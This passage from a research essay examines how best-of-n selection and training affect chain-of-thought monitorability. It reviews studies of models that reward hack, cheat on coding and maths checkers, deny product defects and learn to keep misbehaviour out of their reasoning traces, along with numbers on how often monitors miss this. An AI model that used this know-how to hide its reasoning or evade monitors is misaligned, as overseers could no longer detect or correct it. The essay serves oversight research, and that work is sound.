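- In the coding task, the misspecified reward paid for passing some tests and failing at least one.

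Models trained on the misspecified rewards showed the behavior those rewards encouraged in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the true rewards. A monitor that read the instructions and the trace flagged only 18% of these cases. The traces were mostly about the task as stated. In the length task, for example, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much. A stronger monitor helped little. On the judging task, it caught no more than a weaker one because the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

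The word "degrades" in the title is a little too strong. Models trained on the true rewards hardly ever misbehaved on the length and judging tasks, so there was no earlier recall that could fall. The experiment shows that training can teach a model a behaviour without teaching it to mention that behaviour. The traces themselves did deteriorate in some coding runs, though, shrinking to phrases such as "Output code".

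Selection could not reproduce most of this. If a model practically never exceeds the word limit, best-of-n cannot return a response that does. Coding is different, because even the models trained on the true reward wrote code that passed some tests and failed others in 11% to 15% of responses. At 15%, best-of-8 could return such code up to 73% of the time, more than the 59% to 67% that training reached. But much of that code was presumably just buggy, and a monitor would find no intent in the trace behind an honest mistake. Selection would then return bad code with little warning in the trace, even though the model had concealed nothing.

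Another test by Yan and Hewitt applies directly to models with fixed weights. They gave traces from the trained models to the original model, which had no training on the task, and let it write the output. In the length task, traces that only listed many topics to cover made it exceed the word limit about as often as traces that openly stated that aim. Two traces can therefore be equally effective at producing a behaviour even when one reveals it much more clearly, and a selector that scores only the output would not favour the more revealing trace.

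As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt told the model what its training rewarded. A language model inferred this description from samples and their scores, and the researchers trained the original models again with the description in half of the prompts. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85% on average, while the models still misbehaved in 79% of responses. False alarms also rose, most for correctly trained models on the judging task.

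### Traces and outputs that come apart

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that traces can become misleading even when training puts no pressure on them. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three settings where cheating was easy. In MBPP, a coding task, the model could write code that passed only the two tests it had seen. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as an answer. In the third setting, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean, and it earned a reward for anything that compiled, however trivial.

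The table gives the share of responses that cheated, followed by the accuracy of a monitor that read the traces.

| Training reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% / 92.5% | 99.1% / 31.9% | 85.1% / 16.0% |
| Task and passing the monitor | 72.0% / 28.5% | 96.9% / 6.4% | 98.4% / 0.8% |
| Task, passing the monitor and informative traces | 11.9% / 88.9% | 1.3% / 94.3% | 25.8% / 51.2% |

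Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it depends on how common cheating is. On BigMath, almost every response cheated, both after training on the task alone and after training that also rewarded passing the monitor. Accuracy there is therefore close to recall, the share of cheats the monitor caught. That share was about 32% after training on the task alone and less than 7% when passing the monitor was also rewarded, which is good evidence that training against a monitor hides misbehaviour.

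The evidence for a decline without such pressure is weaker. In a replication of the Lean experiment with a Gemma model, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17% during training on the task alone, while cheating rose from 6% to 83%. The rise in cheating could explain the whole drop, because a monitor that flagged 5% of cheats and 22% of honest responses throughout would have produced the same figures. But Anwar and colleagues also read the responses and found genuine-looking reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, followed by an output that used the trick. In the Lean setting, a judge gave the final traces 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but only about 1 for coverage.

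A selector can also produce a mismatch between trace and output. With fixed weights, the probability of each output after a given trace stays the same, but a selector picks the trace and the output together. Suppose a model follows an honest-looking derivation with an unrelated negative number 1% of the time. If its honest answers are nearly always wrong and the checker accepts negative numbers, best-of-64 could return such mismatches up to 47% of the time. The traces would be as readable as before but less informative about the outputs.

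*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on verifiable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, and links this improvement to a narrower range of responses. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard. Selecting among responses at inference time also narrows the range that users receive, but it favours responses that score well, which are not necessarily easy to monitor.

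Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit a coding environment after being told not to. One run had a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. That model learned to cheat while producing reasoning traces that did not match its outputs, whereas the model without the penalty cheated openly. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a small KL divergence, which is one argument for treating best-of-n as mild, does not guarantee that a model's traces reflect what it does.

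### Rewarding informative traces

The last row of the table adds a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace as well as the prompt can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most

√(2 × I)

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the trace and the behaviour being monitored, given the prompt. If I is 0.02, the trace can add at most 20 percentage points.

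Estimating I for a particular behaviour would require labelled examples, so the researchers reward the mutual information between the trace and the whole output instead. For each prompt, the model writes 16 traces with outputs, and each pair earns a reward based on

log P(output | its own trace) − log (average of P(output | trace) over all 16 traces)

The reward is high when an output is likely after its own trace and unlikely after the others. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the reward is 2.1. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero, because the trace doesn't help predict the output. The published method also divides the reward by the length of the output.

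A high reward does not guarantee that a trace contains what the monitor needs, because a trace can be informative about the output without it. The 94.3% accuracy on BigMath is not strong evidence of recall, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 98.7% of the time. The clearest effect in the table is that the models cheated less.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports recall separately. The researchers applied a version of the reward to three models whose traces had been deliberately damaged, and limited how far training could change the output that follows a given trace. One was the model that had lost monitorability through compression. The other two misbehaved. One of these was a coding model trained to evade a monitor, and the other was a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents describing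 a monitor to deny product defects and to reason less openly about doing so. For these two, multiplying the published averages gives the rates of undetected misbehavior.

| Model | Misbehaviour | Recall | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85.1% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 16.7% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 33.6% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 1.7% |

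The coding model's false alarm rate barely changed, from 2.9% to 3.9%. Most of its gain in correct code came from writing traces that the damaged model would already have followed with correct code. Selection also works by choosing among outputs a model can already produce. Computing the reward takes only the model's probabilities and a group of samples for one prompt, which best-of-n draws anyway, so a system could use the reward as a selection score without any training, though nobody appears to have tried this.

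Such a selector might favour traces that repeat the answer. When Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses.

Training for informative reasoning traces can also reduce accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's traces short, had other models finish them, and rewarded the first model when the others reached its answer. After this training, Qwen3-14B was 4.1 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a hint that had changed its answer, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Adding a separate round of training on correct answers recovered the accuracy and kept part of the gain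 in acknowledgement.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that a model's reasoning stays candid because training never penalises what it contains. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its training had not always met this condition, because the language models that graded responses could read the reasoning traces during part of the reinforcement learning for several of its models.

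OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Access to the traces did not change the graders' scores in any easily measured way, and the models' results on the measure from Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference in that measure.

*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees. It concludes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the disclosure. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the graded traces, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of responses, so 15 responses in a million would be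 penalised. (The review gives 150 in a million, an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

Frontier training runs are so large that even this small share might amount to more training than most published experiments on obfuscation used. OpenAI ran further experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than the released models had, and found no change in the properties of the traces that it tested. Redwood replies that rare admissions might change faster than those properties, though it thinks it unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the grading suppressed evidence of this kind.

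Anthropic also accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* was written before OpenAI disclosed the same mistake. It praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem and noted how willingly OpenAI's models described an intent to misbehave. Candid reasoning is evidently weak evidence that graders did not see the chain of thought during training.

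Training can remove rare admissions from every sample a model writes. A biased grader that chose among samples at inference could also keep them out of the delivered traces, but the model would still write them as often as before, so a developer who logged the discarded samples could find them.

### When selected traces become training data

Developers often train models on selected traces. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a LessWrong review of published training methods, describes how DeepSeek filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before training R1 on the rest. Qwen3's developers excluded traces that showed guesswork, were incomprehensible or contradicted the final answer. Most such filters look harmless. The review warns about filters that combine a flawed score for the action with a judge that penalizes misaligned reasoning.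 Such a filter would keep samples in which the model misbehaves without mentioning it, as in Case B, and the next model would learn from them.

Small preferences can then accumulate. Suppose 1% of traces have some trait, such as leaving out a shortcut that the model took, and a trace with the trait is 1.2 times as likely to be selected as one without it. Selection alone raises the share to 1.2%, however many requests the system handles. If a developer trains a new model to imitate the selected traces and repeats the process, then after *t* rounds

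odds of the trait = initial odds × 1.2ᵗ

The share is 5.9% after 10 rounds, 49% after 25 and 99% after 50.

Mixing in traces from the original model slows or stops this. If they make up half of the training data in every round, the share settles at about 1.2%. If they make up only a tenth, it settles at about 41%. The difference arises because the trait spreads only if its advantage outweighs the dilution: 1.2 × 0.5 is less than one, while 1.2 × 0.9 is more. (The example assumes that each new model copies its data perfectly.)

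Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse the general case, in which people choose among K outputs in each round, usually but not always taking one with a higher reward, and the next model learns from their choices. No output can become more than K times as likely in one round, the same limit as for best-of-n. Over several rounds the limits multiply. With four candidates, ten rounds could make an output up to about a million times as likely, so the protection that best-of-n gives against very rare traces largely disappears.

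They also prove that a model trained only on such choices converges on the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start, and loses all others. When K is very large, *t* rounds of selection and retraining have the same effect as ordinary reinforcement learning from human preferences with a KL penalty of strength 1/*t*, so the penalty weakens with each round.

People's preferences may change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that if users come to like what they often see, whichever output has an early advantage can end up dominating. A large enough share of reference data leads to a single stable outcome instead. A judge model might drift similarly if developers kept updating it on recent traces.

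Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data and small images, where selecting by a classifier's confidence amplified its biases. No published experiment appears to have measured a monitor's recall over repeated rounds of selecting reasoning traces and retraining on them. The closest result covers one round. According to the LessWrong post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, MacDiarmid and colleagues removed the reward hacks from a model's samples and trained another model on the rest, and the second model still learned to reward hack.

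### The dispute over training against monitors

The same post gives both sides of the dispute over whether developers should ever train against monitors. Opponents argue that penalising the traces a monitor flags favours both better behaviour and misbehaviour that is harder to detect. After this training, the developer can no longer use the monitor to tell which of the two resulted.

The post's author cautiously favours using some monitors in training and keeping others for evaluation. All alignment training already relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and several different monitors may be hard to evade at once. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert hidden flaws into code. Reasoning helped the model evade a monitor of its outputs or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both together. In an experiment by the research organisation FAR, models trained against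 a weak lie detector lied more than 85% of the time, while those trained against a strong one lied less than 25%. That is a large improvement, but a rate near 25% would still be too high to call a model honest.

Kaufmann and colleagues expect the effect of training on monitorability to depend on how the rewards for the reasoning trace and the output interact. Monitorability should fall if the rewards conflict, stay the same if they are unrelated, and rise if they support each other. Their experiments confirmed that it falls when the rewards conflict. If this carries over to selection at inference time, the most dangerous kind of score would be one that favours cheating but penalises any mention of it. A preference for readable text would be much less dangerous.

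The opponents' argument applies only in part to selection. Any misbehaving trace that passes a monitor's screening is one the monitor missed, as in Case C, but the model does not learn to evade the monitor while its weights stay fixed. The supporters' argument is stronger for selection than for training. If the model has only a small probability p of writing a misbehaving trace that gets past several different monitors, best-of-n delivers one with probability at most np. This argument still requires monitors that make different mistakes, and frontier models often make the same ones.

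The post illustrates the difference with a numerical example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10% of the models a developer might train are aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the test is easy to circumvent, training against it leaves the share of aligned models at about 10%. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and trains a new one, 50% of the models that pass are aligned, because aligned models that pass (0.1 × 0.9) are as common as misaligned models that pass (0.9 × 0.1).

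The same calculation works for samples from one model, because fixed weights leave the monitor's error rates on each kind of trace unchanged. Repeating the same test would barely raise the 50%, but a second test with the same error rates, and mistakes independent of the first test's, would raise it to 90%.

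## What can be measured and changed in practice

A developer can test whether selection hides misbehaviour in a particular system without settling the general dispute. The test requires a fixed model, a selector, a monitor that isn't used for selection, and tasks whose outcomes reveal misbehaviour regardless of what the trace contains. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measuring monitors could help determine how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

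### Recall against the number of samples

For best-of-n, the test could go as follows.

1. Draw a large pool of traces for each task, for example 256, with the output that follows each one.
2. Score every candidate with the selector, and label every output as misbehaving or harmless from its outcome.
3. Run the held-out monitor on every trace, without telling it the score or whether the output passed its tests.
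4. Calculate what best-of-n would deliver at each n, and plot the monitor's recall, its false alarm rate and the undetected rate against n.

The last step needs no new samples. Rank the N candidates in a pool from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). If the system draws n of them at random, the candidate with rank k wins with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of 256, the top candidate wins a best-of-8 contest 3.1% of the time. Weighting the labels and verdicts by these probabilities gives the best-of-8 result from the whole pool. When n is close to N, the estimate depends on a handful of top candidates, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest.

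This shortcut doesn't work for step-by-step search, because pruning changes what the model goes on to write. The developer has to run the search again at each width.

The values at n = 1 describe the model without selection. If the monitor's recall stays flat as n increases while the undetected rate rises, the score favours misbehaviour in general. If recall falls, the score favours the misbehaviour that this monitor misses. Rescoring the same pool with a different selector shows how much of the change is due to the score.

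A developer without labels can't rely on how often the monitor flags delivered outputs, because that rate can stay the same while undetected cheating rises. In the invented example, the monitor flags 10.0% of traces before selection. In Case B, where selection favors silent cheats and disfavors open ones, it still flags 10.0% of delivered traces, although undetected cheating has risen from 4.5% to 26.9%. The extra flags on silent cheats happen to offset the flags lost on open cheats and honest work.

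### How many cases the test needs

Only misbehaving outputs count towards recall, so rare misbehaviour makes the test expensive. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. For two independent sets of outputs, the number of misbehaving cases needed in each is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

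The measurement takes about 4,000 labelled outputs at each n if 2% of delivered outputs show misbehavior, and about 79,000 if one in 1,000 does. Drawing 64 fresh traces for each of the 79,000 would mean about 5 million traces. Reusing a pool of traces reduces the sampling, but traces for the same task tend to resemble one another, so 256 traces from one task provide much less information than one trace from each of 256 tasks.

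Labels are likely to be a bigger obstacle than computation. Five million traces would take about 220 GPU hours at the rate Bürger and colleagues estimated for an 8-billion-parameter model. But if the true rate of misbehaviour is one in 1,000 and the labelling method wrongly marks 1% of harmless outputs as misbehaviour, there will be about ten false cases for every real one. The measured recall would then mostly reflect how often the monitor flags harmless outputs.

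The test needs far fewer outputs if the tasks provoke misbehaviour. A few hundred may be enough with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. But recall on blatant test-gaming may be a poor guide to recall on subtler misbehaviour.

### Selecting less greedily

If the curves look bad, the simplest remedy is to reduce n, which lowers the limit on how often any rare kind of trace can be selected. A developer can also stop scoring the text of the trace, keep the main monitor out of the selector, or keep n the same and follow the score less strictly.

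*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a method for this.

1. Draw n responses from the model.
2. Give each response i a score, sᵢ.
3. Return one response at random, choosing response i with probability

e^(λsᵢ) / (e^(λs₁) + … + e^(λsₙ))

At λ = 0, the method is equally likely to pick each response. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If one of eight responses scores 1 and the others score 0, setting λ to 2 gives the top response a 51% chance of being picked. This is the notation of Khalaf and colleagues. The original paper divides the score by λ, so a large λ there means weak selection.

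The paper proves that this rule approaches the ideal selector described earlier as the number of samples, n, grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the actual one is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. With λ = 2, this bound is 0.17 nats for eight samples and 0.02 for 64.

A formula in the same paper has a consequence for monitoring that seems at least as useful. If scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n can multiply the probability of any trace by at most

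n × e^λ / (e^λ + n − 1)

which is never more than n and never more than e^λ.

| Samples | Ordinary best-of-n | Soft, λ = 4 | Soft, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 64 | 29.7 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 51.8 | 7.3 |

With λ = 2, even drawing 1,000 samples can make any kind of trace at most about seven times as common. Like the np ceiling, this limit holds for any scorer and requires no labels. It also applies to good traces, so most of the benefit of drawing 1,000 samples is lost.

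Softer selection also helps less when misbehaviour is already common. In Case A, any cheat outscores any honest solution. If cheats score 1 and honest work scores 0, then with eight samples and λ = 2, 33% of outputs cheat, compared with 57% under ordinary best-of-8. The undetected rate falls from 25.6% to 15.0%, which is still more than three times the rate without selection.

### Tuning the strength of selection

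HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n or λ by estimating where stronger selection stops increasing the expected true reward. It needs sample outputs with both a proxy score and a true reward. It converts the proxy scores into percentiles, calculates how much slightly stronger selection would change the expected true reward, and searches for the setting where that change is zero.

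For best-of-n, the condition is

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, as before. In the earlier toy example, the solution is n = 12.5, which matches the peak at 12 or 13 samples. For soft best-of-n with a fixed n, the condition is that the true reward and the score percentile have zero covariance among delivered outputs. If higher-scoring outputs are still better on average within that group, λ should increase. If they are worse, it should decrease.

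In the experiment with reversed scores, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ produced the gain of about 10%. With the naturally flawed proxies, a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall. A developer who has preference data but no true rewards could instead try several settings and compare the results.

HedgeTune relies on the flawed theorem's assumption that the curve has at most one turning point. The counterexample given earlier has two, a peak near n = 3 and a trough near n = 25. The slope is zero at both, so a root-finding routine could return 25, the worst setting. Plotting the whole curve avoids this mistake and needs no extra labels.

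To protect monitoring as well as quality, a developer would have to give a low true reward to misbehaviour that escapes the monitor. Labels for such cases are scarce almost by definition, and they matter for tuning mainly at the top of the score range. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected traces come from the top 1% of scores, but only about ten of 1,000 randomly drawn labelled outputs would fall in that range. Deliberately labelling high-scoring outputs would therefore help more than labelling a larger random sample.

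Gui and colleagues also need independent true labels for their diagnostic, which looks for failures among the highest scores. They present it as an audit to run before deployment, partly because someone could use the same information to optimize against a weak reward model.

A single setting may not work well for two goals. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection with 75 samples on models that control robots, running 60 cases ten times each with ordinary best-of-n and four softer settings. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding rule violations under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a "modest mitigation". Answer quality and monitorability could conflict in the same way.

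Other remedies change the score or the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes selection more pessimistic about the reward model's scores without retraining the model, and notes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking as measured by win rate. The maximin search described earlier penalises sets of similar candidates. All of these methods aim to improve outputs. A response can be better than the other candidates even though its trace leaves out more, so it is still necessary to measure recall.

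A developer could also use the computation in ways that don't require choosing among traces. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model at a higher effort setting could match a larger model at low effort while being easier to monitor, though it used more computation overall. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer also helped it oversee a strong agent, and the benefit grew faster when the monitor could read the agent's trace. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies helped too.

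### Reading the discarded candidates

When a system draws eight traces and returns one, a monitor could also read the other seven. These matter most when selection favours silent cheats over open ones. In Case B, when the system delivers a silent cheat, there is a 31% chance that at least one discarded trace is an open cheat. Such a trace doesn't prove that the delivered solution cheated, but it may describe a trick that a reviewer can then look for in the delivered code.

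Reading more traces also produces more false alarms. At the rates in the invented example, a monitor that reads one random trace catches a cheat 5.5% of the time and wrongly flags an honest trace 4.5% of the time. If it reads all eight, it flags at least one cheat in 36% of cases and at least one honest trace in 31%. Treating any flag as an alarm would overwhelm reviewers, so the system needs a rule for combining the verdicts.

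Suppose a model is always honest on some tasks and cheats half the time on others, with half of its cheats open and half silent. The monitor flags 5% of traces on the first kind of task and 30% on the second. A developer can tell the two kinds apart far more reliably by checking eight traces from a task and requiring at least two flags than by checking one trace.

| Rule | Alarms on honest tasks | Alarms on tasks with frequent cheating |
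|---|---|---|
| One trace, flagged | 5.0% | 30% |
| Eight traces, at least one flag | 34% | 94% |
| Eight traces, at least two flags | 5.7% | 74% |
| Eight traces, at least three flags | 0.6% | 45% |

One flag among eight verdicts is weak evidence that the task is honest, because the seven clean verdicts outweigh the flag. This result is 0.7 times as likely on a task with frequent cheating as on an honest task. Two flags are 5.8 times as likely on the task with frequent cheating.

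Pooling works here because cheating is concentrated in certain tasks. If the model were equally likely to cheat on every task, the other seven verdicts would not help in judging the delivered trace. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's errors are independent across traces. A prompt that reliably causes the monitor to err could produce eight false alarms or eight misses.

Keeping discarded candidates also lets developers check, after an incident, whether the selector had been rejecting traces that disclosed the problem. Monitoring all eight traces takes about eight times as much computation as monitoring one, but a developer could store them all and have the monitor read the discarded ones only when the delivered output looks suspicious.

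### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge little of this without knowing how a system selects its outputs. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), Davies and Bearman propose what frontier developers should report. They treat trace monitoring as a chain of five conditions and attach an indicator to each.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
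| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw traces for qualified outsiders, with details of the base architecture |
| People can read the trace | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The trace reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after post-training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitoring system |
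| The trace adds something to the actions | Monitor performance with actions only, trace only and full context |

They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and rated all three as disclosing the last item fully and the other four partially. The developers use different definitions and tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their figures.

None of the five indicators covers selection at inference. Davies and Bearman chose them from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as how informative it is and whether outsiders can verify it. "Optimization pressure on CoT" scored 12 out of 25 because they considered it commercially sensitive and impossible to verify from outside. They also discuss it as a fact about training. Inference compute per reasoning token scored 16, the same as the indicator chosen for the fifth condition, but they rejected it as too indirect.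 Neither of these two measures would show whether a system chose its reasoning trace from several.

The fourth indicator comes closest, since it calls for developers to identify material differences between the monitoring setup they tested and the one they use in production. A developer who measured recall on single traces but deployed best-of-64 should mention that, although the proposal doesn't list selection as an example. Access to raw traces would not be enough to reveal selection either, because an outsider who receives one complete trace can't tell whether it was the only one generated or was selected from 64.

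Other recent proposals leave the same gap. Redwood Research wants independently verified reports on how much reasoning each near-frontier model can do without interpretable steps. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer check six claims. The first is that monitors cover every internal deployment, but a monitor could run on every request and still read only the selected trace, missing the other candidates. Pachocki and colleagues studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability, but did not study selection.

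There is little public information about developers' own practice. Taylor and colleagues report that language-model monitors now commonly review an agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, but this does not establish whether they see discarded traces. The text available to outsiders also varies by developer. In the tests for *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, the monitor read summaries of the reasoning from Anthropic's models and full traces from the others. Summarizing is another step at which evidence can be lost, so the results from the two groups are not strictly comparable.

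Developers could state the missing facts in a few lines of a system card, the report they publish with a new model: how many candidates the system draws, what the selector scores, which candidates the monitor reads, and how long the developer keeps the rest. Outsiders could not verify these facts from the model's responses alone. But Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees, along with a way for whistleblowers to contact the evaluator, could verify the reports it proposes without revealing a model's architecture. The same approach could work for reports about selection.
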